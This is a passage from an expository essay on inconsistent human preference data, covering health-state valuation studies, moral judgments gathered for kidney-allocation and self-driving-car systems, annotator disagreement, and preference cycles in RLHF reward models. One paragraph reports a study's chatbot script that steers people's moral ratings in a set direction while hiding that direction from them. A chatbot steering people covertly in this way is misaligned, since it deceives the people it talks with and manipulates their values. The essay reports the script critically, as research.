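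Supervision seems to reduce inconsistency a lot. In *Comparison of online and face-to-face valuation of the EQ-5D-5L*, 41.3% of 501 people who did the task online without an interviewer failed to give the worst health state, 55555, the lowest value, compared with 12.2% of 1,134 people interviewed in person. Both groups saw the same kinds of question about the same states, so most of the extra inconsistency online probably came from inattention or misunderstanding, and an analyst would be wrong to treat it as a fact about people's preferences.

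### The feedback module

The second remedy lets respondents check their own answers. After the ten valuations, the feedback module lists the states in the order that the respondent's values imply, with the highest at the top and ties side by side. The respondent can click on any state that seems to be in the wrong place. Unlike participants in the laboratory experiments on revising choices, the respondent does not then give new answers. Stolk and colleagues state that "No attempt is made to derive new cTTO values", and the analysts drop the flagged values.

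The respondent decides which answers are wrong, and the analyst decides what to do about them. Everyone sees the list, whether or not their answers conflict, and the screen doesn't highlight a particular pair, so respondents are under less pressure to make a particular change. They also can't change a value just to make the list look consistent. However, the researcher never learns what value the respondent would have given on reflection, and has fewer answers for the states that people found hardest to place.

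The most detailed published figures come from *Assessing the Use of a Feedback Module to Model EQ-5D-5L Health States* (Wong, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues, 2017), which reports interviews with 1,014 people in Hong Kong. The table groups people by whether their original answers contained a logical inconsistency.

| | Had an inconsistency | Had none |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged at least one state | 147 (51%) | 193 (27%) |
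| Flagged nothing | 140 (49%) | 534 (73%) |

People with an inconsistency were about twice as likely to flag something, so the module did draw attention to real problems. But half of them saw a list with a worse state above a better one and left it unchanged. Of the 147 people who flagged something, 92 removed all their inconsistencies. The article's figure of 285 out of 340 (84%) includes the 193 people who had none to remove. The share of respondents with an inconsistency fell from 28% to 19%.

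Some of this fall is automatic, since removing answers can only remove conflicts. Someone with one conflicting pair among ten states who deleted one state at random would remove the conflict 20% of the time. In Hong Kong, 38 of the 58 people (66%) who had one inconsistent state and flagged one state ended up with no inconsistency, so they were mostly picking the right states.

Results have differed in other countries. Respondents flagged 11% of their values in *Estimating a social value set for EQ-5D-5L in Sweden*, 11.6% in *Estimating the EQ-5D-5L value set for the Philippines*, about 5% in Hong Kong and 3.3% in *The EQ-5D-5L valuation study in Nigeria*. In the Swedish study, the share with one inconsistency fell from 17% to 7%. *Evaluation of Split Version and Feedback Module* (Wong, Shah and colleagues, 2017), a trial in the Netherlands and Hong Kong, also found that the feedback module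 made the data more consistent.

The estimated values changed much less than the number of inconsistencies. In Hong Kong, the value of 21111 was 0.889 without the module and 0.891 with it. The largest change Wong and colleagues report was for the worst state, 55555, which went from −0.803 to −0.864. One likely reason is that some people had valued it too highly, noticed it above milder states in the list, and flagged it. With the new value, curing someone of this state for a year would count as a gain of 1.86 years in full health instead of 1.80, about 3% more. Wong and colleagues' model fitted slightly better without the flagged answers, but removing outlying answers nearly always improves fit, so the better fit is only weak evidence that the new values are closer to what people think.

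People who used the module were younger than those who did not, more likely to have a degree or other post-secondary education (24% against 17%), and less likely to have had a serious illness themselves (19% against 29%). Wong and colleagues suggest that people with stronger cognitive skills used the module more, though education was their only evidence for this. If so, the module mainly removes the mistakes of people who are good at finding them, while the mistakes of those who have the most trouble understanding the task stay in the data.

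*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) used this procedure, drawing on 1,200 interviews and leaving out the values that respondents said they would reconsider. It replaced an earlier English value set that the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on the treatments that the health service in England should pay for, had refused to use because of concerns about its data and modelling. Critics of the earlier study had pointed to its inconsistent answers, among other things. NICE has since adopted the new set, according to Lamb (2026) in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, written for the UK pharmaceutical industry's trade body.

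NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) estimated the new value set's effect on 39 past decisions. Compared with NICE's previous value set, from the 1990s, the cost of gaining one year in full health fell by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. It rose by a median of 59% for non-cancer medicines that improve quality of life without extending it. These changes reflect everything that differs between the two value sets, including three decades of social change, and the feedback module probably accounts for very little of them. They do show how much cost-effectiveness estimates can depend on value sets derived from about a thousand interviews.

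### Deleting inconsistent respondents

Some researchers go further and delete all of an inconsistent respondent's answers. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between options that differ on several features, such as clinics with different waiting times and prices. Researchers often include a test question in which one option is better on every feature, and remove people who choose the other one. Some also remove people who always choose by a single feature, such as price.

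Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, argue for caution because many answers labelled irrational may not be. Someone might choose the more expensive of two clinics because they suspect that the cheaper one cuts corners, a reason the researcher's list of features left out. Deleting such respondents can remove valid preferences, bias the sample and reduce statistical power. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, looked for such reasons by having people think aloud while they answered.

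Lancsar and Louviere add that the standard statistical models may be able to handle these answers, since they already assume some noise. If one clinic leads another by two points on the Bradley–Terry scale, the model predicts that 12% of people will choose the worse clinic by chance. A researcher who deletes these respondents keeps the careful ones, along with careless ones who happened to get the test question right, and so overestimates how decisive the public is.

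Deletion can remove a large part of the sample. In *Identifying and analysing dominant preferences in discrete choice experiments*, a study of out-of-hours care by family doctors, 45% of respondents seemed to choose by a single feature. The researchers analysed these people separately and found that some of them did not rank that feature as the most important. Deleting everyone who failed the test would have removed nearly half the sample, including people the test had misclassified.

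*Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology* shows the same problem in an online time trade-off survey. The researchers set aside people who wouldn't trade any years of life and screened the rest for speed, consistency and informative answers, which left 525 of the 2,001 respondents for the main regression. They had good reason to be strict, since 21% of the valuations took five seconds or less, but with only a quarter of the sample left, it is unclear whose views the results represent.

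The choice of rule can also change the conclusions. *Health State Utilities Associated With Treatment Burden in Cystic Fibrosis* asked patients how much their quality of life would fall with extra physiotherapy or an extra inhaled medicine. The study found no statistically significant reduction across all respondents, but a significant one after excluding the 17 people (33%) whose answers were inconsistent. Those 17 didn't differ significantly from the others in age, illness or other characteristics, although a sample of about 50 could reveal only a large difference. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease* tried seven exclusion rules. Average values were highest when the researchers removed people who hadn't rated pain as the mildest state, and lowest when they removed people with any sign of inconsistency. The states ranked in the same order under every rule.

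Deleting inconsistent responses can change who is represented, probably in a predictable direction. Wong and colleagues cite Canadian research in which people with inadequate health literacy were more likely to give inconsistent values. Removing these people would shift a value set towards the views of those who find such questionnaires easy, whereas NICE requires a representative sample so that the values reflect the views of the whole public.

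National studies differ on whether and when to exclude respondents for inconsistent answers. According to *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’*, Spain, Poland and Portugal excluded people who had valued a logically better state more than 0.5 below a worse one. *EQ-5D-5L* reports that the Romanian study used the feedback module first, then excluded anyone whose answers about the worst state were still inconsistent. In the UK, Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) decided against excluding anyone for inconsistency. Under the protocol in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*, they planned to drop the values that respondents themselves flagged and the data collected by interviewers who broke the rules, and to report how large the remaining inconsistencies were.

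The UK rule is the easiest to defend. If an interviewer failed to explain the task, there is reason to distrust the answers whatever they were, and a respondent who flags a value has withdrawn it. For the remaining conflicts, researchers can fit the model with and without the doubtful answers and publish both sets of results, as the Nigerian researchers did for the answers their respondents flagged. The conflicts need resolving only if the two value sets lead to different decisions about treatments, in which case the researchers should ask the respondents to value the flagged states again.

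## Inconsistent moral judgments collected to guide AI systems

The hospital could also use the kidney respondent's answers to train software that suggests who should get each new kidney. Researchers have built experimental systems of this kind for kidneys, food donations and self-driving cars. A mistake or a passing mood during the survey can then affect people the respondent never considered.

### From verdicts on pairs to a model

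Researchers describe each case, such as a patient, by a few features, show people two cases at a time and ask which should have priority. They then look for feature weights that reproduce the answers. In a typical version of the Bradley–Terry model, a patient's score is the sum of their features, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose each year of waiting is worth 0.3 points and each young child 1 point. A has waited seven years and has no children, so A scores 2.1. B has waited three years and has two young children, so B scores 2.9. Under the model, A has a 31% chance of being the respondent's choice. Because the weights apply to any patient, the software can also rank patients who weren't in the survey.

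Like any method that gives each patient a number, the model can't reproduce a cycle. The weights can't represent the three-year rule either, because it makes waiting time decisive in some comparisons and irrelevant in others.

Unstable answers, and choices that break the respondent's own principles, also end up in the training data.

### How stable moral verdicts are

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues with a much larger group. Both studies showed participants 60 pairs of patients per session. Six of those pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time.

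| | Boerstler and colleagues, second study | Keswani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 52 | 404 |
| Sessions | up to 10 in two weeks | 3 to 5 in up to two weeks |
| Features per patient | 5 | 8 |
| Answers that differed from the person's usual choice | 1% or less on easy pairs, 12–14% on contested pairs | 6–20%, depending on the pair |

In one of Boerstler and colleagues' contested pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. The group chose the first patient 53% of the time, and the average person stuck to their usual choice 86% of the time. Someone who flipped a coin at each of 20 presentations would score about 59% on this measure, because one patient would usually come out ahead by chance. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer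 every time on all six pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and found that the best predictor of unstable answers was how similar the two patients' scores were. The number of features on which the patients differed explained little. This is a problem for anyone training a model, because close calls are the most informative questions. A close call shows how many years of life a respondent would trade for a dependant, whereas an easy pair shows only that they prefer 20 more years to five.

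Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. This comparison understates how consistent people are with themselves, because the single-session models had at most 60 answers to learn from, while the models used to compare different people were trained on all of each person's sessions. Models of a fictional respondent who applied one fixed rule without error agreed on only 88.6% of pairs between sessions, so much of the disagreement comes from fitting models to so few answers.

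The larger study probably understates instability in the general public. Of the 1,227 people who passed its attention checks, only 404 finished at least three sessions, and those who dropped out may have been less careful.

#### Whether a changed answer is a change of mind

Keswani and colleagues divided participants by how often they repeated their answers and by how similar the models of their different sessions were. Most were either stable on both measures (147) or unstable on both (153).

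People who gave stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and looking only at what mattered most to them, or they may have been working out what they thought and settled on a simpler view. Keswani and colleagues point out that software should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second, but that people's choices alone can't show which case it is.

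People who were unstable on both measures kept using many features but changed how much weight they gave each one. Models trained on their individual answers had an error rate on new answers about 16 percentage points higher than models of the stable group. For most of the sessions used for training, these models also became less accurate over time. Some of the extra error is unavoidable when answers are this unstable.

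Asking a question twice in one session and again days later helps to distinguish slips from changes of view. Slips alone produce conflicting answers equally often whatever the gap, so if answers conflict more often between sessions than within them, the person's views have probably shifted. Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

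*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling people's judgments about kidney allocation repeatedly over time, to increase the chance that they are deeply held rather than fleeting. This works well against slips. But if someone has changed their mind, averaging their answers gives a view between their old and new ones, which they may never have held.

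### A vote among models of 1.3 million people

Moral Machine is a website that shows people dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must hit one of two groups. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a system that could decide for the car. It works in four steps:

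1. **Collect comparisons.** Each visitor sees 13 dilemmas per session. Twenty-three features describe each outcome, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many are children, athletes or dogs.
2. **Fit a model to each voter.** An outcome's value to the voter is a weighted sum of its features plus random noise. The weights are those that make the voter's answers most likely.
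3. **Average the voters' weights.** This gives one summary model, because a car with failing brakes has no time to consult a million models.
4. **Choose the outcome with the highest score under the summary model.**

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the last step gives the same result as applying almost any standard voting rule to the summary model, apart from ties.

Because the second step includes random noise, every answer is possible under the model, and a contradictory one only pulls the weights slightly towards itself. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that visitors may be poorly informed or hurried and may answer inconsistently, but expect much of this noise to cancel out when the system combines the voters. Vincent Conitzer and colleagues had earlier argued similarly that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes.

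Averaging cancels out errors that are as likely to go one way as the other. But if the pictures lead most visitors to overlook whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, averaging a million votes will preserve the mistake.

The averaging also gives more consistent voters more influence. Suppose one voter spares pedestrians 98% of the time, and two others spare passengers 75% of the time. If nothing else differs between the outcomes, the model gives these voters weights of about 2.05, −0.67 and −0.67 for sparing pedestrians. The average is 0.23, so the car spares the pedestrians, although two of the three voters usually choose the passengers. Giving less consistent voters less influence may be justified, but here it is a side effect of the arithmetic.

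The reported accuracy gives little evidence of whether the models describe the voters. On 3,000 test cases, the summary model picked the same outcome as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures measure how much is lost by averaging the individual models into the summary model. Noothigattu and colleagues had to use simulated voters to test the fitting of individual models, because nobody knows which outcome the real voters would have chosen together. With 20 simulated voters and ten features, the system picked the right one of five options 84.3% of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% of the time with 100.

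Real visitors made only about 14 comparisons each. A model with 23 adjustable weights can often reproduce all 14 answers, including any that the visitor would take back on reflection, so a perfect fit would not show whether the visitor was consistent. The site also generates its dilemmas at random, so it almost never shows a visitor three outcomes in all three pairings, which a cycle would require.

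*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to the whole approach because it uses survey data as a proxy for moral facts. The answers show what people think, but checking a car's decisions against them assumes that people are right. Noothigattu and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that ethicists don't agree on the principles either, so an approximation based on society's views is the best available. That may justify using people's judgments, but it doesn't show that we should use their first, unexamined answers.

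### Letting people choose the model that represents them

Two of the researchers behind the voting system, Ritesh Noothigattu and Ariel Procaccia, also worked on *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), a project that let participants examine their own models. The team worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit that collects surplus food from shops and sends it to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff had to decide which organisation would get each donation. Sending food to the nearest one saves volunteers' time but can leave poorer areas with less.

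The 23 initial participants were staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each built a model of their own views over several sessions:

1. They answered 40–50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, thinking aloud. A program fitted weights to the answers, much as in the Moral Machine system.
2. They wrote their own scoring rule, giving points for factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. They tried the rule on three to five new pairs and adjusted it. Thirteen people then answered another 50–100 questions to retrain the fitted model.
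3. They answered 50 new questions as a test. A researcher showed them both models as graphs, labelled only X and Y, and went through every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. The participant then chose which model represented them better.

Of the 15 people who reached the last step, ten chose the fitted model and five chose the rule they had written. *WeBuildAI* gives the accuracy of the fitted model and the written rule on the 50 test questions for 14 of these people. On average, the fitted models matched 83% of answers and the written rules matched 78%. The fitted model was more accurate for ten people, the written rule was more accurate for three, and the two tied for one.

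This isn't a fair comparison between learning from cases and stating principles. The test consisted of more cases, which favours the model trained on cases. Many participants also built that model last, after writing the rule had clarified their thinking, so the ten who chose it weren't necessarily endorsing their first answers.

The participants' reasons are more informative than the totals. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. While writing her rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, then used the new questions to check whether she could stick to that. A manager at a recipient organisation chose his written rule over the fitted model, although the rule matched only 76% of his answers and the model matched 90%, so a researcher choosing for him by accuracy would have picked the model he rejected. He thought policy should come from principles,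 and he trusted neither his answers to the pairs nor the model built from them.

A member of 412 Food Rescue's staff, by contrast, chose the model fitted to her answers over the rule she had written. Her rule favoured poorer areas, while her answers to the pairwise comparisons gave more weight to travel time. She found the rule appealing as an ideal but preferred the model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

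Lee and colleagues combined the models by having each one rank all the possible recipients and giving points for each position in the ranking. The participants had asked for unequal voting power, and on average gave the staff 46% of it, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. The researchers then simulated five months of past donations. The bottom half of organisations received about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the staff's actual decisions, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation doesn't show that revising the models caused the improvement, because the researchers didn't compare them with models that people hadn't examined.

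The procedure also takes much more time. The sessions took at least four hours per person, not counting the extra questions. At the study's rate of $10 an hour, sessions for 1.3 million people would cost more than $50 million. A developer could still use the procedure with a few hundred people and compare the models those people chose with the models fitted to their first answers.

Even this procedure leaves no room for someone who stands by a cycle, since both models give every recipient a score.

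### When a principle conflicts with a case

Lee and colleagues wanted participants to reach what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's general principles and their judgments about particular cases fit together. A person reaches it by going back and forth between the two and revising whichever seems less secure.

*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes an example from Rawls, the principle that whatever the majority wants is just. The principle seems plausible at first, but it would allow a majority to ban a minority's religion. We are more confident that people have a right to freedom of conscience than that majorities are always right, so the principle has to change.

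Suppose the kidney respondent says that age shouldn't matter, and then sees that they chose C over A because C is younger. They could:

- switch to A, and keep the principle
- drop the principle, and accept that age matters
- limit the principle, for example by letting age decide only when everything else is close
- realise that age stood for something else, such as the years of life a transplant would add.

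The last two options create a principle that the respondent didn't have, so an analyst couldn't have found it in the original answers. They also affect many more comparisons. Switching the answer on C and A changes one item in the training data, while giving age no weight affects how the software ranks every pair of patients who differ in age.

In the lottery experiments on revision, people could drop a rule but not rewrite it, whereas in reflective equilibrium they write and revise the rules themselves. In "wide" reflective equilibrium, they also consult background theories, including findings from psychology and sociology, which can count against even a strong intuition. For example, a respondent who favoured C because young patients "have more to gain" could check how many years a transplant adds at each age.

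Different people can reach different equilibria, and the same person's equilibrium may depend on the starting point. Several of Lee and colleagues' participants found the pairs emotional because they pictured real organisations, whereas one said that writing rules felt "robotic". If cases draw attention to travel time and rules draw attention to poverty, a person who starts with cases may reach a different equilibrium than if they had started with rules. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to begin with cases or with rules.

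Whoever guides respondents' reflection can also steer it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) gives a script for a chatbot that asks people why they rated an event as they did, offers a comparison and a principle or two, and invites them to adjust the rating slightly. Much of the script would suit an honest attempt at reflective equilibrium, but it also sets a direction for the adjustment and tells the chatbot not to mention that direction. Anyone using an AI system to help respondents reflect should therefore publish its instructions, and ideally give a random half of respondents a version that argues the other way.

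### Correcting judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who worked on both of the repeated kidney studies, and his colleagues have proposed correcting moral judgments for ignorance, confusion and bias. Under their proposal, AI should follow the judgments people would make without these flaws, not simply the ones they give in a survey. This goes further than having analysts repair a cycle, because it can also overturn consistent answers, such as those of someone who always puts patients of one race last.

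Ignorance is the easiest of these to deal with. If a respondent thinks a transplant will give a 70-year-old another 30 years, the researcher can give them the real figure and ask again. Confusion needs a little more care, but comprehension questions and repeated pairs will catch much of it. In both cases the respondent can usually see the mistake and correct their answer.

The main objection to having analysts remove bias is that they then decide what counts as bias. The patients in Keswani and colleagues' study differed in past violent crimes, alcohol consumption and obesity, as well as in medical prospects. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* notes that some people think features such as criminal records and drug use should affect who gets a kidney, while others vehemently disagree. If an analyst removes the weight on criminal records as a bias, the software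 reflects the analyst's view on that question, no matter how many people took the survey.

Analysts can correct for bias without changing any answers, by choosing what to leave out of the questions. Lee and colleagues left out the type and address of each organisation because these might hint at clients' race, gender or age and lead to discriminatory answers. Few people would object, but the researchers still made this correction in advance and on everyone's behalf. Moral Machine, by contrast, included gender and fitness, and the weights its voters gave them went into the average.

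One answer to the objection is to hold people only to their own standards. Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions to rank the features by importance, and compared these rankings with the weights the models had learned. If someone says that obesity shouldn't matter but their answers give it a large weight, they have their own reason to make a correction. The researcher can show them the gap and let them decide whether to change their stated view or their answers. This is self-revision again, and it falls well short of the full proposal because it gives respondents who endorse their prejudice no reason to change.

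Correcting for those people requires a moral argument that doesn't depend on the survey. The hospital might have a good one, and the law often settles the matter, as it does for racial discrimination in many countries. Setting such limits openly as rules for the software would be more honest than adjusting respondents' answers and presenting the result as public opinion. Publishing the model's rankings before and after each correction would show readers how much of the outcome comes from the analyst.

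### What labelling projects do with conflicting answers

Labelling projects pay people, called annotators, to judge cases or outputs so that an AI system can learn from the results. When labels conflict, a project can:

- re-annotate, by sending the case back to the people who labelled it
- adjudicate, by having a majority or a senior annotator pick one label
- keep every label and train on the disagreement.

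In moral domains, most projects never have to decide whether to ask a person to revise inconsistent answers or have analysts repair them. Keswani and colleagues describe asking people once as the standard approach, and researchers who do this can't see an annotator contradict an earlier label. Boerstler and colleagues write that researchers have standard measures of agreement between annotators but pay little attention to whether each annotator agrees with themselves.

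Disagreement between annotators is easier to see than inconsistency in one annotator's answers, and projects usually handle it by combining the answers. This can drown out minority opinions, and although it suits a project that needs one policy for everyone, it doesn't suit a tool meant to reflect one doctor's views. An adjudicator who looks at one case at a time also can't notice a cycle of preferences.

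Some training methods allow for conflicting answers without resolving them. Keswani and colleagues cite one that gives more weight to a person's latest choices and another designed to withstand noisy feedback. The first makes sense if people are changing their minds for good reasons, and the second if they are making slips. A developer who doesn't know why the answers conflict can't tell which method to use, and both methods leave the annotator out of the decision. For people who consistently weigh many features but give unstable answers, Keswani and colleagues suggest that software could follow their current preferences and point out where they contradicted themselves.

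Annotators can also see how other people judged a case before they give a final answer. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) tests how this affects verdicts on everyday dilemmas. Participants gave a verdict and rated their confidence in it. They then saw how controversial the dilemma was, how certain the group was, or both, before giving a final verdict. A control group did a different task between the two verdicts. Labelling projects could include a similar control group, because it shows how many annotators would have changed their labels without seeing other people's judgments. They should be more careful about showing those judgments, because if annotators move towards the majority, the final labels will agree more but the agreement will no longer come from independent judgments.

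Re-annotation needn't be expensive if a project repeats only close calls, where taking the majority of three answers would remove most slips. Repeating easy cases would add almost nothing, since Boerstler and colleagues' participants gave their usual answer to these at least 99% of the time. The project could spend the money saved on asking annotators to explain the cases where their answers still conflict.

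## How reward models handle cycles in human comparisons

Chatbot developers also rely on comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers to it, then picks the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

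### How training repairs a cycle

A reward model is usually a language model that outputs one number instead of text. Training repeats four steps over many comparisons:

1. The model scores the answer that the annotator chose and the one they rejected.
2. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between the scores into the probability of the annotator's choice.
3. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. It is 0.11 if the model gave the actual choice a 90% chance, 0.69 for a 50% chance and 2.30 for a 10% chance.
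4. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss.

Suppose many annotators compare three answers to one prompt. They choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 70%. The three score differences must add up to zero, so the model can't predict 70% for all three pairs. As with the kidney patients, the best it can do is give A, B and C the same score. Every prediction is then 50%, and the average loss is 0.693. A model that could predict 70% for each pair would have a loss of

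−0.7 × ln 0.7 − 0.3 × ln 0.3 = 0.611.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) calls the difference, 0.082 here, the agreement cost. It remains even if the model can tell the answers apart perfectly.

This is analyst repair that goes unnoticed. An economist who deletes or reverses choices can report how many, but a developer normally sees only an average loss over thousands of prompts, where a strong cycle looks the same as three answers that people couldn't tell apart.

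When the majorities differ in size, the repair overturns some of them. Suppose annotators choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 70% and C over A 60%. If each pair comes up equally often, the fitted scores put A first and tie B with C. The model predicts that 60% of annotators will choose A over C, although 60% choose C over A.

The next stage of training can magnify small differences between scores. The developer trains the chatbot to maximise its average score minus τ times a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. At the optimum, a lead of 0.1 in score multiplies an answer's odds by e^(0.1/τ), which is about 22,000 when τ is 0.01. So if chance gives A a lead of 0.1 in the 70% cycle, the chatbot will almost always give A, although 70% of annotators prefer C to A.

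Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimisation. This method uses the same Bradley–Terry link, and Dong and colleagues show that it leads to the same loss of agreement.

### One annotator's cycle and a pooled cycle

The 70% figures combine many people's answers, so we can't tell from them whether any one person contradicted themselves. A single annotator can produce a cycle by changing criteria between questions. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes an annotator who judges two pairs of sentences by grammar and the third by fluency. That annotator may well want to change an answer after seeing all three together.

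A pooled cycle can arise when nobody has made a mistake:

| Annotator | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A | B | C |

Three annotators can each rank A, B and C consistently and still form a cycle as a group, with two-thirds preferring A to B, two-thirds preferring B to C, and two-thirds preferring C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the 18th-century French mathematician who described it. Asking the annotators to resolve the cycle would mean asking at least one of them to give up a consistent opinion.

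The size of the majorities can help distinguish the two kinds of cycle. By the inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues tested, the three majority shares add up to at most 200% if everyone answers from a ranking. The annotators in the table reach exactly 200%. The 70% cycle reaches 210%, so some annotators must have given cyclic answers, either sincerely or by making mistakes more often on one pair than on the others. This check works only if the same people, or equally representative groups, judged all three pairs.

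#### How likely pooled cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, simulated ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three answers. About 6% of these divisions led to a cycle. With three annotators who each pick a ranking at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) lead to a cycle.

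Longer lists of answers contain many more triples. If the same three annotators rank ten answers at random, 6.7 of the 120 triples will be cyclic on average. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. (Dong and colleagues describe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators, but it is the list of answers that grows.)

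The theorem assumes that annotators rank answers independently and that differences in the answers' popularity stay within fixed limits. Real answers to a prompt may include some that almost everyone rejects, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often cycles occur among the few answers that annotators usually compare.

A cycle among some of the answers also needn't affect which one is best. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three answers form a cycle, but a majority prefers a fourth answer to each of them. The fourth answer also has the most wins under their percentages, so a reward model trained equally on all pairs would rank it first.

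#### Majorities that training overturns without a cycle

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no majority is tied, a set of scores that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the majorities form no cycle. Even then, training may find scores that disagree with a majority. Suppose three annotators rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by three votes to two, but B beats C by five votes to none, so B wins seven votes and A wins six. The Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by total votes won when every pair is compared equally often, so it puts B first.

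The same votes could come from five people who would all rank A first after careful reading. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models annotators who notice some differences more easily than others. If C's flaws are obvious next to B but easy to miss next to A, the votes can favour the better answer in every pair and still lead the reward model to rank B above A. These votes contain no conflict to show the annotators, but more time or a fact-check might change how they vote.

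### Whether anyone sees all three pairs

An annotator can produce a cycle only by judging all three pairs of a triple, and most preference datasets make this impossible or very unlikely.

On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. According to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), each prompt gets a single judgment. No visitor therefore compares the same three answers with one another. The Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) don't identify voters, so nobody can trace one person's votes on the same three models over time. Bakshi and colleagues could group votes by voter in their data, but votes on different prompts are weak evidence of a contradiction.

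Other datasets have people judge several answers to a prompt in formats that rule out cycles. In PRISM, which Bakshi and colleagues also analysed, 1,396 people rated two to four answers numerically on one screen.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons covering 300,000 questions, but most of the comparisons can't reveal cycles in human preferences. They come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and in the original dataset, one comment counted as preferred to another if it was posted later and still had a higher score. Comments ranked by score can't form a cycle, so these labels would look transitive even if every reader's preferences were cyclic.

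None of these sources reports how many annotators judged all three pairs in a triple of answers. Annotators rarely do so when pairs are assigned at random. Four answers to a prompt make six pairs, and an annotator who judges three of them at random covers a complete triple only 20% of the time. Developers who want to find cycles in an individual annotator's judgments have to assign complete triples deliberately.

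### Measurements of cycles in preference data

The available measurements mostly concern pooled votes. Xing tested whether any set of model scores could explain 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part of the votes, like the remainder in HodgeRank, was larger than sampling error would normally produce (p = 0.008).

That result doesn't show that any three models form a cycle. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) explains that the cyclic part produces a cycle only when it outweighs the part that scores can explain. For example, the professor who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70% has log-odds that add up to 3.5 around the loop. Scores would require zero, but his majority choices still give the order A, B, C. Xing's voters also wrote their own prompts, so the cyclic part may come from combining people with different tastes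 and questions.

Bakshi and colleagues used 1.8 million votes on 129 models to test how much cycles matter for predicting votes. They compared the Bradley–Terry model with more flexible ones, including one that can represent cycles. On votes held back from fitting, Bradley–Terry scores had an average loss of about 1.05, counting ties as a third outcome. The flexible models lowered this loss by at most 0.0002, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs that were never compared in the data used for fitting.

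The same study did find that Bradley–Terry scores consistently underestimate how often the stronger of two closely related models wins. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied. This may be because similar answers differ in only a few details, which makes it easier to see which is better. These errors rarely change the order of the models. After Bakshi and colleagues corrected for them, the new leaderboard had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the old one.

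*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) found that a Bradley–Terry ranking of Arena models kept the majority order in only 77% of triples where one model beat a second and the second beat a third. The other 23% needn't be cycles, because counting wins can reverse a majority even when there is no cycle, as it did with the five annotators.

#### Cycles in the choices of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, and researchers can easily show a model all three pairs in a triple. Jahan and colleagues found cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Choosing at random would give 25%. The researchers treated a triple as untestable if one answer won both its comparisons. If they left such triples out of the total, the rates are too high. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for the overall judgments of Llama 3 8B.

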